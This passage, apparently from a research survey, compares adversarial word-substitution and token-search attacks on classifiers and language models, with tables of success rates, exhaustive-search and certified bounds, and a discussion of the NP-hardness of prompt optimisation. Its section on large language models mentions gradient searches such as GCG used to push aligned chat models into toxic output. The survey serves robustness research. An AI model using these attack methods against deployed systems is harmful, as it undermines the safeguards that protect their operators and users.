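Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Search for a Search Method*, looked for the cause of the near ties on short texts. They repeated the BERT attacks on MR and SNLI with the same constraints and then without any, allowing the 50 nearest neighbours of each word as substitutes. They also added very simple attacks. One goes through the words in random order and tries the most distant allowed substitute for each, keeping it if the score rises. Another samples substitutes at random and keeps those that raise the score, returning to the same words until the label changes or it reaches a limit.

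The results on MR, with average queries in brackets, were as follows.

| Search | With constraints | Without constraints | Words changed without constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most distant substitute | 12.3% (5) | 78.3% (11) | 27.1% |
| Repeated random sampling | 17.3% (15) | 98.7% (16) | 37.5% |
| Ranking by deletion | 17.0% (30) | 99.8% (148) | 16.4% |
| Greedy | 20.6% (35) | 100% (1,112) | 9.2% |
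| Particle swarm | 22.0% (2,456) | 100% (4,010) | 10.5% |

The constraints leave very few texts to search. Berger and colleagues found that at the required similarity of 0.9, a word in the vector vocabulary has 0.72 neighbours on average. Most words have none, and the rest average 2.63. If a film review has a similar mix of words, five or six words in a twenty-word sentence can change, which gives roughly 1,200 possible texts. The other constraints reduce this further. Particle-swarm search used about twice as many queries as scoring all of these texts would take.

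Without constraints, the opposite happens. There are so many ways to change the label that random sampling finds one after about 16 queries, fewer than deletion ranking needs to order the words in a twenty-word sentence. The random attack queries the model after each substitution and keeps only improvements, so it is a simple randomised version of local search. Unlike the other searches, it may change the same word repeatedly. It changes 37.5% of the text, four times as many words as greedy search, so the meaning is unlikely to survive.

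Berger and colleagues conclude that the benchmark tasks are too easy and their constraints too strict for meaningful research on search methods. This is convincing for the two settings they tested, where good and mediocre searches have nearly the same success rate. It does not extend to the whole benchmark of Yoo and colleagues, because a better search made a large difference on Yelp with WordNet substitutes, where deletion ranking succeeded on 54.3% of the reviews and particle-swarm search on 74.9%.

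### Local search and gradient-guided search

Local search was not part of that benchmark. Liu and colleagues tested it by taking five earlier attacks and replacing only the search algorithm. They attacked 75,909 texts of 10 to 100 words across 26 settings, which covered classification, question answering and translation. They counted an attack as failed if it changed more than a quarter of the words. Each search ran until it succeeded or stopped by itself, so there was no common query budget.

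Some of the results are as follows, with average queries in brackets.

| Earlier search | Model and dataset | Earlier search's success | Local search's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle swarm | BERT, IMDB | 94.8% (5,375) | 94.2% (4,332) |
| Particle swarm | BERT, SNLI | 76.4% (2,151) | 76.4% (233) |
| Genetic | LSTM, IMDB | 94.6% (2,257) | 99.3% (665) |
| Ranking by weighted saliency | Convolutional, AG's News | 81.5% (75) | 87.5% (173) |
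| Ranking by deletion | BERT, MR | 78.6% (128) | 92.9% (614) |

Local search used fewer queries than particle-swarm search and the genetic algorithm in all eight comparisons, and had a higher success rate in seven. An equal query budget would probably not reverse these results, although averages alone cannot rule this out. Liu and colleagues describe the reduction in queries as an order of magnitude in six of the eight comparisons, but their figures support this in about three. In the others, queries fell by a factor of between 1.2 and 4.8.

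Local search succeeded more often than deletion or weighted-saliency ranking in every comparison, but it used two to six times as many queries. These results show that a longer search finds more successful texts, but not which search would win if both had to stop after 75 or 128 queries.

Liu and colleagues also compared local search with ordinary greedy search in six settings, which isolates the value of undoing changes. Local search won each time but needed 6% to 42% more queries. The largest gain was 3.0 points, for BERT on IMDB, and the other five were between 0.1 and 0.7 points. Differences this small are hard to interpret. For BERT on SST-2, the paper gives the success rate of local search as 89.57% in one place and 88.90% in another, a discrepancy larger than the 0.25-point gain over greedy search.

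Lei and colleagues limited the number of changed words and measured running time instead of queries. All three searches used the same substitutes against the same convolutional classifier.

| Dataset | Words allowed to change | Gradient method | Greedy | Gradient-guided greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 5% | 9.9% | 26.2% | 39.7% |
| News | 20% | 12.8% | 28.4% | 45.4% |
| Emails | 5% | 0.9% | 5.1% | 12.9% |
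| Emails | 20% | 3.4% | 24.9% | 45.3% |
| Yelp | 5% | 4.2% | 12.7% | 20.7% |
| Yelp | 20% | 9.1% | 45.0% | 55.9% |

The gradient-guided search performs best in every row, but part of its lead may come from dropout noise, which hurts greedy search, and from the loosely enforced edit limit. Its result also does not apply to attackers who can only send queries, because the search uses the model's gradients.

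### Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation uses earlier queries to predict which untried texts will score well. *Query-Efficient and Scalable Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Discrete Sequential Data* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2022) adapts it to word substitution. The attack fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts each untried text's score and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. The model treats two texts as similar if they share many words, and it learns how much each position matters.

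The attack divides a long text into blocks of neighbouring words and starts with the block whose deletion changes the score most. Within a block, it considers texts one change away from the best one so far, and queries a varied batch of those with the largest expected improvement. It then refits the model and repeats. Unlike word importance ranking, it can return to a position and reverse an earlier choice. Once the label has changed, a second phase looks for a successful text with fewer changed words.

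Lee and colleagues compared this attack with each earlier attack, using the earlier attack's search space and query budget. The bracketed averages for BERT include queries on texts where the attack failed, so they are not directly comparable with the averages from Yoo and colleagues.

| Earlier search | Dataset | Earlier search's success | Bayesian optimisation's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking by weighted saliency | AG's News | 57.1% (367) | 77.4% (217) |
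| Ranking by deletion | AG's News | 84.7% (346) | 96.0% (154) |
| Particle swarm | AG's News | 67.2% (65,860) | 70.8% (5,176) |
| Ranking by weighted saliency | Yelp | 94.3% (1,036) | 99.2% (486) |
| Ranking by deletion | Yelp | 93.5% (461) | 99.8% (319) |
| Particle swarm | Yelp | 98.8% (86,611) | 98.8% (283) |

The last row is the most striking. Both searches succeeded equally often on Yelp, but particle-swarm search used about 300 times as many queries.

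The average query counts for Bayesian optimisation also include the second phase. On AG's News with WordNet substitutes, the attack used 124 of its 217 queries to search for a changed label, and on MR it used 25 of 94. Weighted saliency used 143 queries on MR and succeeded less often.

Bayesian optimisation keeps its advantage when both searches are compared on the same texts. On AG's News, weighted saliency fooled BERT on 267 texts and Bayesian optimisation on 363, with 262 in common. On those 262, weighted saliency averaged 311 queries and Bayesian optimisation 154, including its second phase. But weighted saliency succeeded on five texts where Bayesian optimisation failed, so an evaluator who runs both will find more weaknesses than either finds alone.

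This is the strongest evidence for a more elaborate search at low query counts. But the comparisons leave out ordinary greedy search, beam search and local search, all of which beat ranking methods when they have enough queries, so it is uncertain whether Bayesian optimisation beats them too. Bayesian optimisation also needs computing time between queries to refit its model, although it still finished faster than weighted saliency when attacking a large version of XLNet, another transformer classifier, on Yelp.

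### Attackers who see only labels

Success rates are of little use for comparing many label-only attacks, because the attacks begin with the same random step. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *SSPAttack*, report that this step reduced BERT's accuracy on MR from 85.0% to 1.0%. Every attack in their comparison started from these misclassified texts, so the useful comparison is how close each attack brought them to the originals.

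SSPAttack restores original words wherever doing so keeps the label wrong, then swaps the remaining substitutes for closer synonyms. On IMDB reviews, it produced texts more similar to the originals, with fewer changed words, than both a genetic algorithm and TextHoaxer, a gradient-estimation attack, at budgets of 100, 400, 700 and 1,000 queries. Liu, Xu and colleagues also attacked two commercial services with 100 film-review sentences and 750 queries each. Against Google Cloud, SSPAttack changed 7.7% of the words with a similarity score of 80.3%, compared with 8.1% and 74.8% for TextHoaxer.

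The ranking of the other two attacks depended on the target model. The genetic algorithm produced texts closer to the originals than TextHoaxer did for the ordinary convolutional and LSTM classifiers on AG's News and IMDB, but TextHoaxer did better on versions trained to resist attacks. A ranking from one model may therefore not hold for a more robust one, which matters for all the comparisons above because their targets were mostly BERT, LSTMs and other classifiers of that generation.

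### Is the score approximately submodular for transformers?

Yoo and colleagues suggest, based on their findings, that the attack problem is approximately submodular when the target is a transformer such as BERT. If so, attackers could use methods designed for submodular functions, which have already reduced the queries needed to attack image classifiers. Approximate submodularity would also help explain why greedy search often does nearly as well as beam search.

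A tie between greedy and beam search does not show that the submodularity ratio is high. Both build a text through changes that look good early on, so they can miss the same solution. If the score in the twenty-word sentence rises only when four particular substitutions are all present, greedy search and a beam of width eight would both almost certainly miss that combination. They would tie even though the submodularity ratio is zero.

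Even a close match between greedy search and the true worst case would not show that submodularity is the reason. When positions have several substitutes, greedy search on a monotone submodular score can still reach only about half the optimum. A close match could equally mean that substitutions interact only weakly, whether they reinforce one another or overlap. Success rates also hide differences in the score, because a search that stops at 0.51 and one that stops at 0.99 both count as successful. On MR and SNLI with word vectors, a simpler explanation is that the search space contains few texts.

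The benchmark's results are even evidence against a special property of transformers. The following figures, calculated from those results, show how far greedy search was behind the most successful search, in percentage points.

| Dataset and substitutes | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Yelp, word vectors | 7.7 | 1.9 |
| Yelp, HowNet | 3.4 | 0.6 |
| Yelp, WordNet | 11.7 | 4.4 |
| MR, word vectors | 1.2 | 0.6 |
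| MR, HowNet | 3.8 | 1.4 |
| MR, WordNet | 6.4 | 2.4 |

Greedy search fell further behind the best search against BERT than against the LSTM in every row. The LSTM was easier to fool, which left less room for improvement, but the difference remains when the best search's lead is measured as a share of greedy search's failures. On Yelp with WordNet substitutes, that share was 32% for BERT and 22% for the LSTM, and it was higher for BERT in the other five rows too.

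Direct measurements are more informative than comparisons between searches, but Liu and colleagues tested only for exact submodularity. To test the conjecture, researchers would have to measure the separate and joint gains of many groups of substitutions, in original and already altered texts, for several kinds of model. They would also have to specify whether the score is a probability or log-odds.

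## How far do heuristic searches fall short of the true worst case?

Comparing searches gives only a lower bound on the optimality gap, the difference in score between the worst case and the best text a search found. If one search reaches a score of 0.60 and another reaches 0.70 on the same text, the first falls short of the worst case by at least 0.10, and possibly by much more, because the second may also be far from it. In the AG's News comparison by Lee and colleagues, Bayesian optimisation missed at least five vulnerable texts and weighted-saliency ranking missed at least 101, but the comparison cannot show how many both missed.

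The size of the gap also depends on the measure. In the earlier film sentence, greedy search ends at 0.45 and the worst case is 0.80, so it falls short by 0.35 in score and also misses a successful attack. A search that stopped at 0.51 would have succeeded and left a gap in score only. A search that changes five words when two would be enough has a gap in the number of edits. Over a whole test set, the gap in success rate is the accuracy under attack minus the robust accuracy. The experiments below measure success, edits or distances between word vectors. None gives the gap in score, although exhaustive search finds the worst-case score without extra computation.

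### Exhaustive search on small spaces

Huang and colleagues measured the exact gap in success rate between a heuristic attack and exhaustive search. They attacked shallow convolutional classifiers with HotFlip, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of each substitution and beam search to combine promising ones. They then ran the same classifiers on every allowed text. The attacker could make up to three typos or three synonym substitutions in a film-review sentence, or up to two typos in a news item.

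In the table, a text is vulnerable if the model classifies it correctly but some allowed alteration changes the label. The last column, calculated from the accuracies, gives the share of vulnerable texts on which HotFlip succeeded.

| Space | Training | Accuracy on originals | Under HotFlip | Under exhaustive search | Vulnerable texts found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, typos | Ordinary | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% | 62% |
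| Film reviews, typos | On HotFlip's examples | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% | 8% |
| Film reviews, synonyms | Ordinary | 84.8% | 71.3% | 69.8% | 90% |
| Film reviews, synonyms | On HotFlip's examples | 85.0% | 76.8% | 74.6% | 79% |
| News, typos | Ordinary | 89.5% | 75.4% | 65.1% | 58% |
| News, typos | On HotFlip's examples | 90.5% | 85.5% | 81.6% | 56% |

The gap is largest in the second row, where a model trained on examples generated by HotFlip kept 74.9% accuracy against HotFlip, but only 25.8% of the texts were safe from every allowed set of typos. The same attack found 62% of the vulnerable texts on the ordinary model, so its performance on one model is a poor guide to its performance on another.

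HotFlip came closest to the true worst case with synonyms, where a sentence had at most 5,136 versions, compared with 1,436,026 for typos. Huang and colleagues observe that the gap is larger in the larger search space. Size does not fully explain the gap, because on the ordinary models HotFlip found a smaller share of the vulnerable news items than of the film sentences vulnerable to typos, even though news items had at most 260,282 versions.

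Some of the texts that HotFlip missed need only one change to switch the classifier's label. The label went from negative to positive when "seen" became "sern" in the review "you 've seen them a million times", and another sentence changed label when "gives" replaced "provides". Ordinary greedy search would have found the typo in its first step, within 26 queries. At least part of HotFlip's gap therefore comes from inaccurate gradient estimates rather than from the difficulty of combining changes.

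*Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2020) makes the same comparison with edits that can also change the length of a text. The table below shows the results for its ordinarily trained models, with the last column again calculated from the accuracies.

| Text and allowed edits | Under HotFlip | Under exhaustive search | Vulnerable texts found |
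|---|---|---|---|
| News: two swaps of neighbouring letters, two typos | 71.5% | 60.1% | 58% |
| News: two deleted letters, two typos | 79.0% | 62.5% | 34% |
| News: two inserted letters, two typos | 79.1% | 59.0% | 29% |
| Film reviews: two deleted stop words, two synonyms | 68.9% | 64.4% | 75% |
| Film reviews: two repeated words, two synonyms | 55.8% | 47.9% | 77% |
| Film reviews: all three kinds of word edit, two of each | 54.8% | 42.4% | 69% |
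| Film reviews: one swap, one typo | 36.5% | 23.0% | 75% |
| Film reviews: one deleted letter, one typo | 50.7% | 25.8% | 51% |
| Film reviews: one inserted letter, one typo | 51.0% | 24.4% | 49% |

HotFlip missed about half of the vulnerable film reviews even when the attacker could make only two edits in total. It did worst with deleted and inserted letters. A likely reason is that these edits shift every later letter, which greatly changes the model's input and makes a linear estimate less reliable.

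The search spaces had to stay small enough to enumerate fully, so edits to the news items could fall only within the first 30 or 35 characters. Allowing four deletions and one typo anywhere in a 300-character text would give about 20 billion versions.

Both studies tested only HotFlip, so their numbers do not apply directly to searches that query the model for real scores. The same enumeration could also measure the gap for greedy or beam search.

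### Tests with a known solution

When a space is too large to enumerate, an evaluator can still find one successful text by brute force and then check whether a search finds that text or another that works. If the search finds none, this proves that the search is weak, because a solution exists.

Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, built such tests for the language model GPT-2. They took a short passage from Wikipedia, put many token sequences in front of it and recorded which token the model produced next. After "Barack", GPT-2 almost always continues with "Obama", but after "The first name [Barack", it is likely to close the bracket instead. The attacker must find a sequence that produces the rare continuation. When there were too many sequences to try, they sampled a million.

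The tests covered two gradient-based attacks: ARCA, which improves one token at a time, and GBDA, which optimises a probability distribution over tokens. The attacker controlled 2, 5, 10 or 20 tokens, and the results are averages over eight sets of tests.

| Tokens allowed, relative to the known solution | ARCA | GBDA |
|---|---|---|
| Same number | 11.1% | 3.1% |
| Twice as many | 14.6% | 6.2% |
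| Five times as many | 25.8% | 8.8% |
| Ten times as many | 30.6% | 9.5% |

Brute force scores 100% because the tests include only cases it had solved. Random guessing is a more informative baseline. Carlini and colleagues set the target's probability at one in a million. If this is the share of random sequences that produce the target, a million random guesses have a 63% chance of solving a test, far better than either attack. But this comparison does not control for computing time. The tests also leave out cases whose solutions are too rare for sampling to find, and these may be harder for the attacks as well.

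These results are for attacks from early 2023. Carlini and colleagues ran the tests to learn why the same attacks mostly failed to make aligned chat models produce toxic text, and conjectured that a better search would succeed. Within weeks, Zou, Wang and colleagues confirmed this with GCG, a gradient-guided greedy search over tokens, showing that the earlier attacks had failed because the searches were weak rather than because the models were robust. But GCG's success does not show how many existing solutions it misses, which can only be measured on tests with known solutions.

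### Interval bound propagation

A certified bound limits the worst case from the other side. An attack that succeeds on some texts shows that robust accuracy can be no higher than the accuracy that remains. A certificate shows that it can be no lower than the share of texts proven safe. Interval bound propagation computes such a certificate in three steps:

1. At each position, collect the vectors of all allowed words and record the smallest and largest value of each entry.
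2. For each unit in the next layer, work out the smallest and largest output that these ranges permit.
3. Repeat this layer by layer up to the output. If no wrong label can overtake the true one, the model is robust on the text.

The method takes about as much computation as two runs of the model, however many texts the space contains. But its ranges include combinations that no text produces. Suppose a word has the vector (1, 0) and its only substitute has (0, 1). Each entry ranges from 0 to 1, so the method must also allow for (1, 1), which belongs to neither word. If the label changes when the two entries add up to more than 1.5, the substitution cannot change it, because the sum is 1 for both words. But the method computes an upper limit of 2, so it cannot certify the text. Every later layer loses precision in the same way, because the method computes each unit's range as if all its inputs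 could reach their extremes together.

Jia and colleagues allow every word to change, so they need only these ranges. Huang and colleagues also limit the number of changes to m. They take the word vectors of each text with a single change and move them m times as far from the original. A text with m changes is the average of the m corresponding points, so it lies inside the region spanned by all such points. For the first layer, checking the corners of this region is enough. But the region also contains points where one word has moved m times as far as its substitution would move it, so the bound gets looser as m grows.

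Jia and colleagues compared the certificates with a genetic attack that had a population of 60 and ran for 40 iterations. The true robust accuracy lies between the two figures in each row.

| Model and dataset | Training | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, IMDB | Ordinary | 0.1% | 7.9% |
| Convolutional, IMDB | With randomly altered texts | 0.3% | 35.2% |
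| Convolutional, IMDB | To improve the certificate | 74.2% | 75.0% |
| LSTM, IMDB | To improve the certificate | 63.0% | 64.7% |
| Bag of words, SNLI | Ordinary | 2.3% | 40.5% |
| Bag of words, SNLI | With randomly altered texts | 7.7% | 68.5% |
| Bag of words, SNLI | To improve the certificate | 72.7% | 75.0% |

The third row is strong evidence that a heuristic can come close to the worst case in a huge search space. Among the 1,000 reviews tested, the genetic attack missed at most eight vulnerable ones, even though a typical IMDB review has about 10³¹ versions. Computing the certificates for all 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while the attack took over three hours.

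This evidence applies only to models that Jia and colleagues trained to have tight certificates. For the convolutional model trained with randomly altered texts, 349 of the 1,000 reviews withstood the genetic attack but could not be certified as robust. The attack may have found every vulnerable review, or it may have missed hundreds.

### Weak attacks and loose certificates

A bracket can be wide because the attack missed many vulnerable texts or because the certificate failed to verify many safe ones. Only exhaustive search can measure how much each contributes. Huang and colleagues describe interval bounds as very loose for models not trained with them. As an extreme case, suppose the bounds certify none of the film reviews on their ordinary models. The brackets then divide as follows.

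| Film reviews | Bracket | True robust accuracy | Width due to the attack | Width due to the certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 0–36.5% | 10.3% | 26.2 points | 10.3 points |
| Synonyms | 0–71.3% | 69.8% | 1.5 points | 69.8 points |

A stronger search would therefore help most with typos, while only a better certificate would help much with synonyms. The width of a bracket does not show which of the two would narrow it.

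Changing the word vectors can tighten a certificate without changing the attack. Huang and colleagues suspected that ordinary vectors place synonyms too far apart, which makes the ranges too wide, so they tried counter-fitted vectors, which bring synonyms closer together. With these vectors, the bounds could certify up to 33.2% more texts for the ordinary model with one substitution allowed.

### Pseudo-dynamic programming

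Estimating the gap in the number of edits requires different bounds, on the text's *robustness radius*. This is the largest number of changes that the model withstands, whichever words the attacker picks. If an attack succeeds with five changes, the radius is at most four, and if exhaustive search finds no successful attack with two or fewer changes, it is at least two.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, designed a search for successful texts with few changes. It works through the positions one at a time:

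1. Keep the K texts with the highest scores so far, starting from the original.
2. Draw some of these texts, favouring those with higher scores, and try every substitute at every remaining position. Choose the position where the best result is highest.
3. Combine each of the K texts with every option at that position, including the original word.
4. Stop if one of the new texts succeeds within the limit on changes. Otherwise, repeat.

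Without the limit of K, this would be an exhaustive search. Exact dynamic programming, as in the earlier example with short windows, drops a partial solution only when another is certain to be at least as good. This search drops texts with low current scores, even though a low-scoring text may still lead to the worst case. Yang and colleagues therefore call the method *pseudo*-dynamic programming and do not claim that it always finds the optimum.

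In the film sentence, the search considers "charming" first because replacing it with "cute" gives the largest gain. With K = 2, it later keeps only texts that contain "cute", so it never reaches the version with only "crafty" and "minor". With K = 4, it keeps every combination and finds that version. Beam search with a width of two succeeded on this sentence because it didn't use one of its two places for the unaltered text.

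Yang and colleagues compared their search with TextFooler and with the particle-swarm search of Zang and colleagues, using the same substitutes and constraints for all three. Each position had at most five substitutes, and an attack counted as a success only if it changed less than a quarter of the words. The results for BERT are below, with the average share of words changed in brackets.

| Dataset | TextFooler | Particle swarm | Pseudo-dynamic programming |
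|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 33.8% (14.0%) | 60.7% (12.1%) | 65.0% (11.8%) |
| IMDB | 71.4% (8.5%) | 87.1% (4.3%) | 89.9% (2.9%) |
| SNLI | 63.6% (15.8%) | 58.7% (16.1%) | 84.5% (15.1%) |

On 498 of the 1,000 IMDB reviews, the new search needed fewer changes than either rival, and neither rival needed fewer on any review. Both rivals therefore made more changes than necessary on about half of the reviews. This is again only a lower bound, because the new search may not have found the minimum either. Yang and colleagues also did not give the searches a common query budget.

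The other bound came from taking 200 randomly chosen texts from each dataset and testing every version of them with up to four changes. The table gives the share of texts for which none of these versions fooled BERT.

| Changes allowed | MR | IMDB | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 87.3% | 28.6% |
| 2 | 60.0% | 74.1% | 12.0% |
| 3 | 43.5% | 61.5% | 7.6% |
| 4 | 32.5% | – | 6.4% |

These figures are exact for the sampled texts and do not depend on interval bounds, but they are slow to compute. Proving that an IMDB review was safe from three changes took an average of 6,448 seconds, or about 1.8 hours, so Yang and colleagues did not report results for four changes.

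Comparing the two tables gives a rough estimate of the gap in success rate for BERT. An average SNLI hypothesis has eight words, so a limit of a quarter of the words allows about two changes. Exhaustive search succeeded in 88.0% of cases with up to two changes, while pseudo-dynamic programming succeeded in 84.5%, TextFooler in 63.6% and particle-swarm search in 58.7%. An average MR sentence has twenty words, so the limit allows about five changes. Exhaustive search succeeded on 67.5% of MR sentences with only four changes, while pseudo-dynamic programming succeeded on 65.0% and TextFooler succeeded half as often as exhaustive search.

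The comparison is rough because the attacks and the exhaustive search used different samples, and individual texts may be much longer or shorter than the average. With 200 texts, sampling error can shift the exhaustive figures by about five or six points, which is enough to explain the shortfall of pseudo-dynamic programming but not TextFooler's larger one.

Yang and colleagues also measured how common successful alterations are by drawing 5,000 random versions of each text, with up to a quarter of its words changed. For 90.7% of the IMDB reviews, BERT classified more than 90% of these versions correctly, although the directed search found a version that BERT misclassified for 89.9% of reviews. Most reviews therefore have alterations that cause an error, but these are usually a small share of the possible alterations.

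A failed random search is therefore weak evidence of robustness. If 5,000 random versions of a text all keep their label, we can be 99.5% confident that at most about 0.1% of all possible versions would change it. In a space of 10³¹ texts, that still allows up to about 10²⁸ successful attacks. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026) recommends reporting a failed attack together with its search procedure, and not as evidence of robustness against a stronger attacker. It also gives conditions under which a finite search approximates the full space well, such as dense coverage by the tested texts, but these conditions rely on a linear approximation of the model.

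### Distances between word vectors

In *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation*, La Malfa, Wu and colleagues (2020) measure the size of a change by how far the word vectors move. The *maximal safe radius* is the distance from the original text to the nearest point where the label changes. They compute a lower bound on this radius by enclosing each layer's outputs between straight lines, which are usually tighter than simple ranges.

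Monte Carlo tree search gives the upper bound. Each level of the tree changes one more word. The search tries random substitutions at each branch and spends more time on the branches that reduce the model's confidence most. The distance from the original to any successful text is an upper bound on the radius.

The results for single-word substitutions with 50-dimensional GloVe vectors are below. Distances are fractions of the largest possible distance between words.

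| Dataset | Average lower bound | Average upper bound | Words with a successful substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 0.018 | 0.951 | 5.1% |
| AG's News | 0.005 | 0.898 | 10.8% |
| SST | 0.007 | 0.646 | 37.4% |
| NEWS | 0.001 | 0.679 | 34.0% |

The average upper and lower bounds for SST differ by a factor of about 90, mostly because of how La Malfa and colleagues treat failed searches. When the search finds no successful substitute for a word, they set that word's upper bound to the maximum distance of 1. This applies to 62.6% of the words in SST, which contribute 0.626 to the average upper bound of 0.646. The remaining words must therefore average only about 0.05. That is about eight times the average lower bound, although that bound is averaged over all words.

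Better attacks and certificates could not close this gap completely, because the safe radius covers every point in the vector space, including points that correspond to no word. The nearest point where the label changes may lie between words, closer than any successful substitute. A model can therefore have a small safe radius even if no real substitution changes its label.

For a convolutional classifier with short word vectors, however, the certified lower bound on some IMDB words exceeded the maximum distance, so replacing one of these words with any other word in the vocabulary, related or not, could not change the label. Such certificates became rare with longer vectors. On SST, the average lower bound fell from 0.278 with five-dimensional vectors to 0.002 with 100-dimensional ones. La Malfa and colleagues attribute this to weaker robustness, and their tree search showed the same trend.

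### Certificates for transformers

Interval bounds become too loose in deep networks. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that they gave no usable result for BERT because the intervals widen exponentially with the number of layers. The paper certifies 90.6% accuracy on Yelp and 76.5% on IMDB with a smoothing method, which averages predictions over many randomly altered versions of the input. The certificate applies to this averaged classifier, so it cannot show how many vulnerable texts an attack on ordinary BERT has missed.

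Other researchers are trying to tighten the bounds for the transformer. Zhang and colleagues cite early work by Shi and colleagues (2020), who combined a forward pass that computes bounds with a more precise backward one. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) and *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026) address the same problem. *S-GBT* (2026) seeks certificates specifically for word substitution, allowing every word to change to one of its nearest neighbours.

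For large language models, *CluCERT* (2025) also uses smoothing. It draws 1,000 altered versions of each input and reports the share of inputs it can certify against a given number of changed words. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the certified robustness of large generative models as comparatively little studied.

Exact measurements of the gap are therefore limited to small spaces and older models. Huang and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues enumerated spaces for small classifiers, and the largest reported space had about 1.4 million texts. Yang and colleagues measured the gap for BERT and an LSTM, allowing up to four changes. With five substitutes per word, a twenty-word sentence then has at most about 3.2 million versions. Jia and colleagues bracketed the worst case narrowly over far larger spaces, but only for models trained to be certifiable.

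No study here compared greedy, beam and particle-swarm search with exhaustive search on the same transformer and the same texts. The 200 texts per dataset that Yang and colleagues searched exhaustively would be enough for a first test. Running each heuristic on them with the same edit budget would show exactly how far its success rate falls below that of exhaustive search. Recording the highest score the exhaustive search finds for each text would also give the gap in score.

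## What changes when the target is a large language model?

An attacker usually swaps words in an existing text when the target is a classifier, but often adds free tokens when the target is a large language model. Each free token can be any entry in the model's vocabulary V, so k = |V| − 1 and m = n. Fifteen free tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can be chosen in about 3 × 10⁷⁰ ways.

The score changes too, because the output is a generated text instead of a label. The attacker typically chooses a target text with tokens t₁, …, t_T and minimises the loss

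loss(x) = −Σ log p(tᵢ | x, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁),

where x is the input, including the free tokens. The score is minus the loss, so the worst case is the input with the lowest loss. A loss of 0 means that the model is certain to produce the target, and a loss of ln 2, about 0.69, means that it does so with a probability of one half. Computing the loss takes only one query, because the model can read the target and return the probability of each of its tokens.

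A low loss is sufficient for success but not necessary. Under *greedy decoding*, the model always outputs the most probable next token. If the loss is below ln 2, every target token has a probability above one half, so greedy decoding produces the target. But greedy decoding also produces a ten-token target with a loss of 12.0 if each token has a probability of only 0.3 and is still the most probable option at its position.

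### Why finding the best prompt is NP-hard

In the prompt problem that Yu and colleagues prove NP-complete, the input is a transformer with all its weights, a list of questions with desired answers, a loss limit α, and two numbers c and d. The task is to decide whether a single prompt can bring the average loss over all questions down to α or less. The prompt may have at most c · ℓᵈ tokens, where ℓ is the number of tokens in the longest answer. This length limit keeps the problem in NP, because running the model on a longer prompt might not take polynomial time.

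The hardness proof turns a 3SAT problem with r variables and s clauses into a small transformer. Its vocabulary has one token per variable and one per clause. The only question is the first clause token, and the answer lists the other clause tokens in order. The transformer works as follows:

1. An attention layer averages the vectors of all tokens so far. This tells the network what share of the text each token makes up.
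2. A variable counts as true if its token's share is above 1/r, and as false if the share is below 1/(r + s + 2).
3. Each step of the answer tests one clause. The correct next token gets an output above zero only if that clause is true, while r + 1 other tokens always get exactly zero.

If a prompt lowers the loss to ln 2 or less, the whole answer has a probability of at least one half, and so does each of its tokens, which means every clause must be true. Conversely, a solution to the 3SAT problem gives a prompt that repeats the token of each true variable 3s times, in any order. The proof checks separately whether making all variables true, or all false, solves the problem. With ten variables and ten clauses, this prompt has up to 270 tokens and the answer has nine.

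The network needs some repairs to work as described. As printed, it penalises the correct next token for every earlier clause token in the text, including those in the answer so far. If nine of the ten variables are true, the correct token's reward at the last step is at most 129 and its penalty is 321, so the model almost never completes the answer even though all clauses are true. The printed attention scores also give more weight to copies of the latest token, whereas the proof needs a plain average. Equal attention scores, larger constants and more repetitions in the prompt fix these errors and keep everything polynomial in size, so the theorem still holds.

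The repaired network also shows that the minimum loss is hard to approximate. With twenty variables and twenty clauses, the minimum is below 0.00001 if some prompt makes all the clauses true. Otherwise, some step gives the correct token an output of zero or less, and the loss is at least ln 22, or about 3.09. The ratio between these two losses keeps growing with the size of the 3SAT problem. Therefore, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time search can guarantee a loss within any fixed factor of the minimum for every transformer.

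Yu and colleagues show that the problem is also NP-complete under greedy decoding, where the task is to decide whether some prompt of limited length makes the model output exactly the desired answers. This again holds even for a single question. The proof uses the same network, but each correct token only has to be the most probable one. Finding the prompt that produces the most correct answers is NP-hard too.

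### One trained model and a short prompt

In these proofs, the 3SAT instance determines the model's weights and vocabulary size. An attacker usually faces one trained model whose weights and vocabulary are fixed. If the number of free tokens is also fixed, the search space has a constant size and NP-hardness does not apply. That constant may be 3 × 10⁷⁰, which is too large to search exhaustively, but the theorem does not show that the search is hard for this particular model.

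Finding a prompt that produces a given answer could still be hard for a fixed model if questions and prompts can be of any length. Suppose a model could read any 3SAT formula in the question, check whether the prompt gives a valid solution, and answer "yes" only if it does. Finding a prompt that produces "yes" would then be as hard as solving 3SAT. Real models make mistakes and can read only a limited amount of text, so this argument does not establish whether the search is hard for them either.

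Yu and colleagues also limit their conclusion to searches for the global optimum. It does not cover the gradient methods people use in practice, most of which reach only a local optimum.

The 270-token prompt in the example is much longer than the answer. When the prompt is much shorter than the answer, a suitable prompt may not exist. A prompt can give a probability above one half to at most one answer of a given length. With a vocabulary of 50,000, five-token prompts can therefore produce at most one in 3 × 10²³ of all ten-token answers this reliably. Yu and colleagues prove that, for any fixed transformer, the prompt's effect on the average loss per token shrinks towards zero if the prompt's length grows more slowly than the answer's, because later parts of the answer depend less and less on the prompt. A high loss after a search with a short prompt may therefore be close to the optimum.

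### Reaching a similarity threshold

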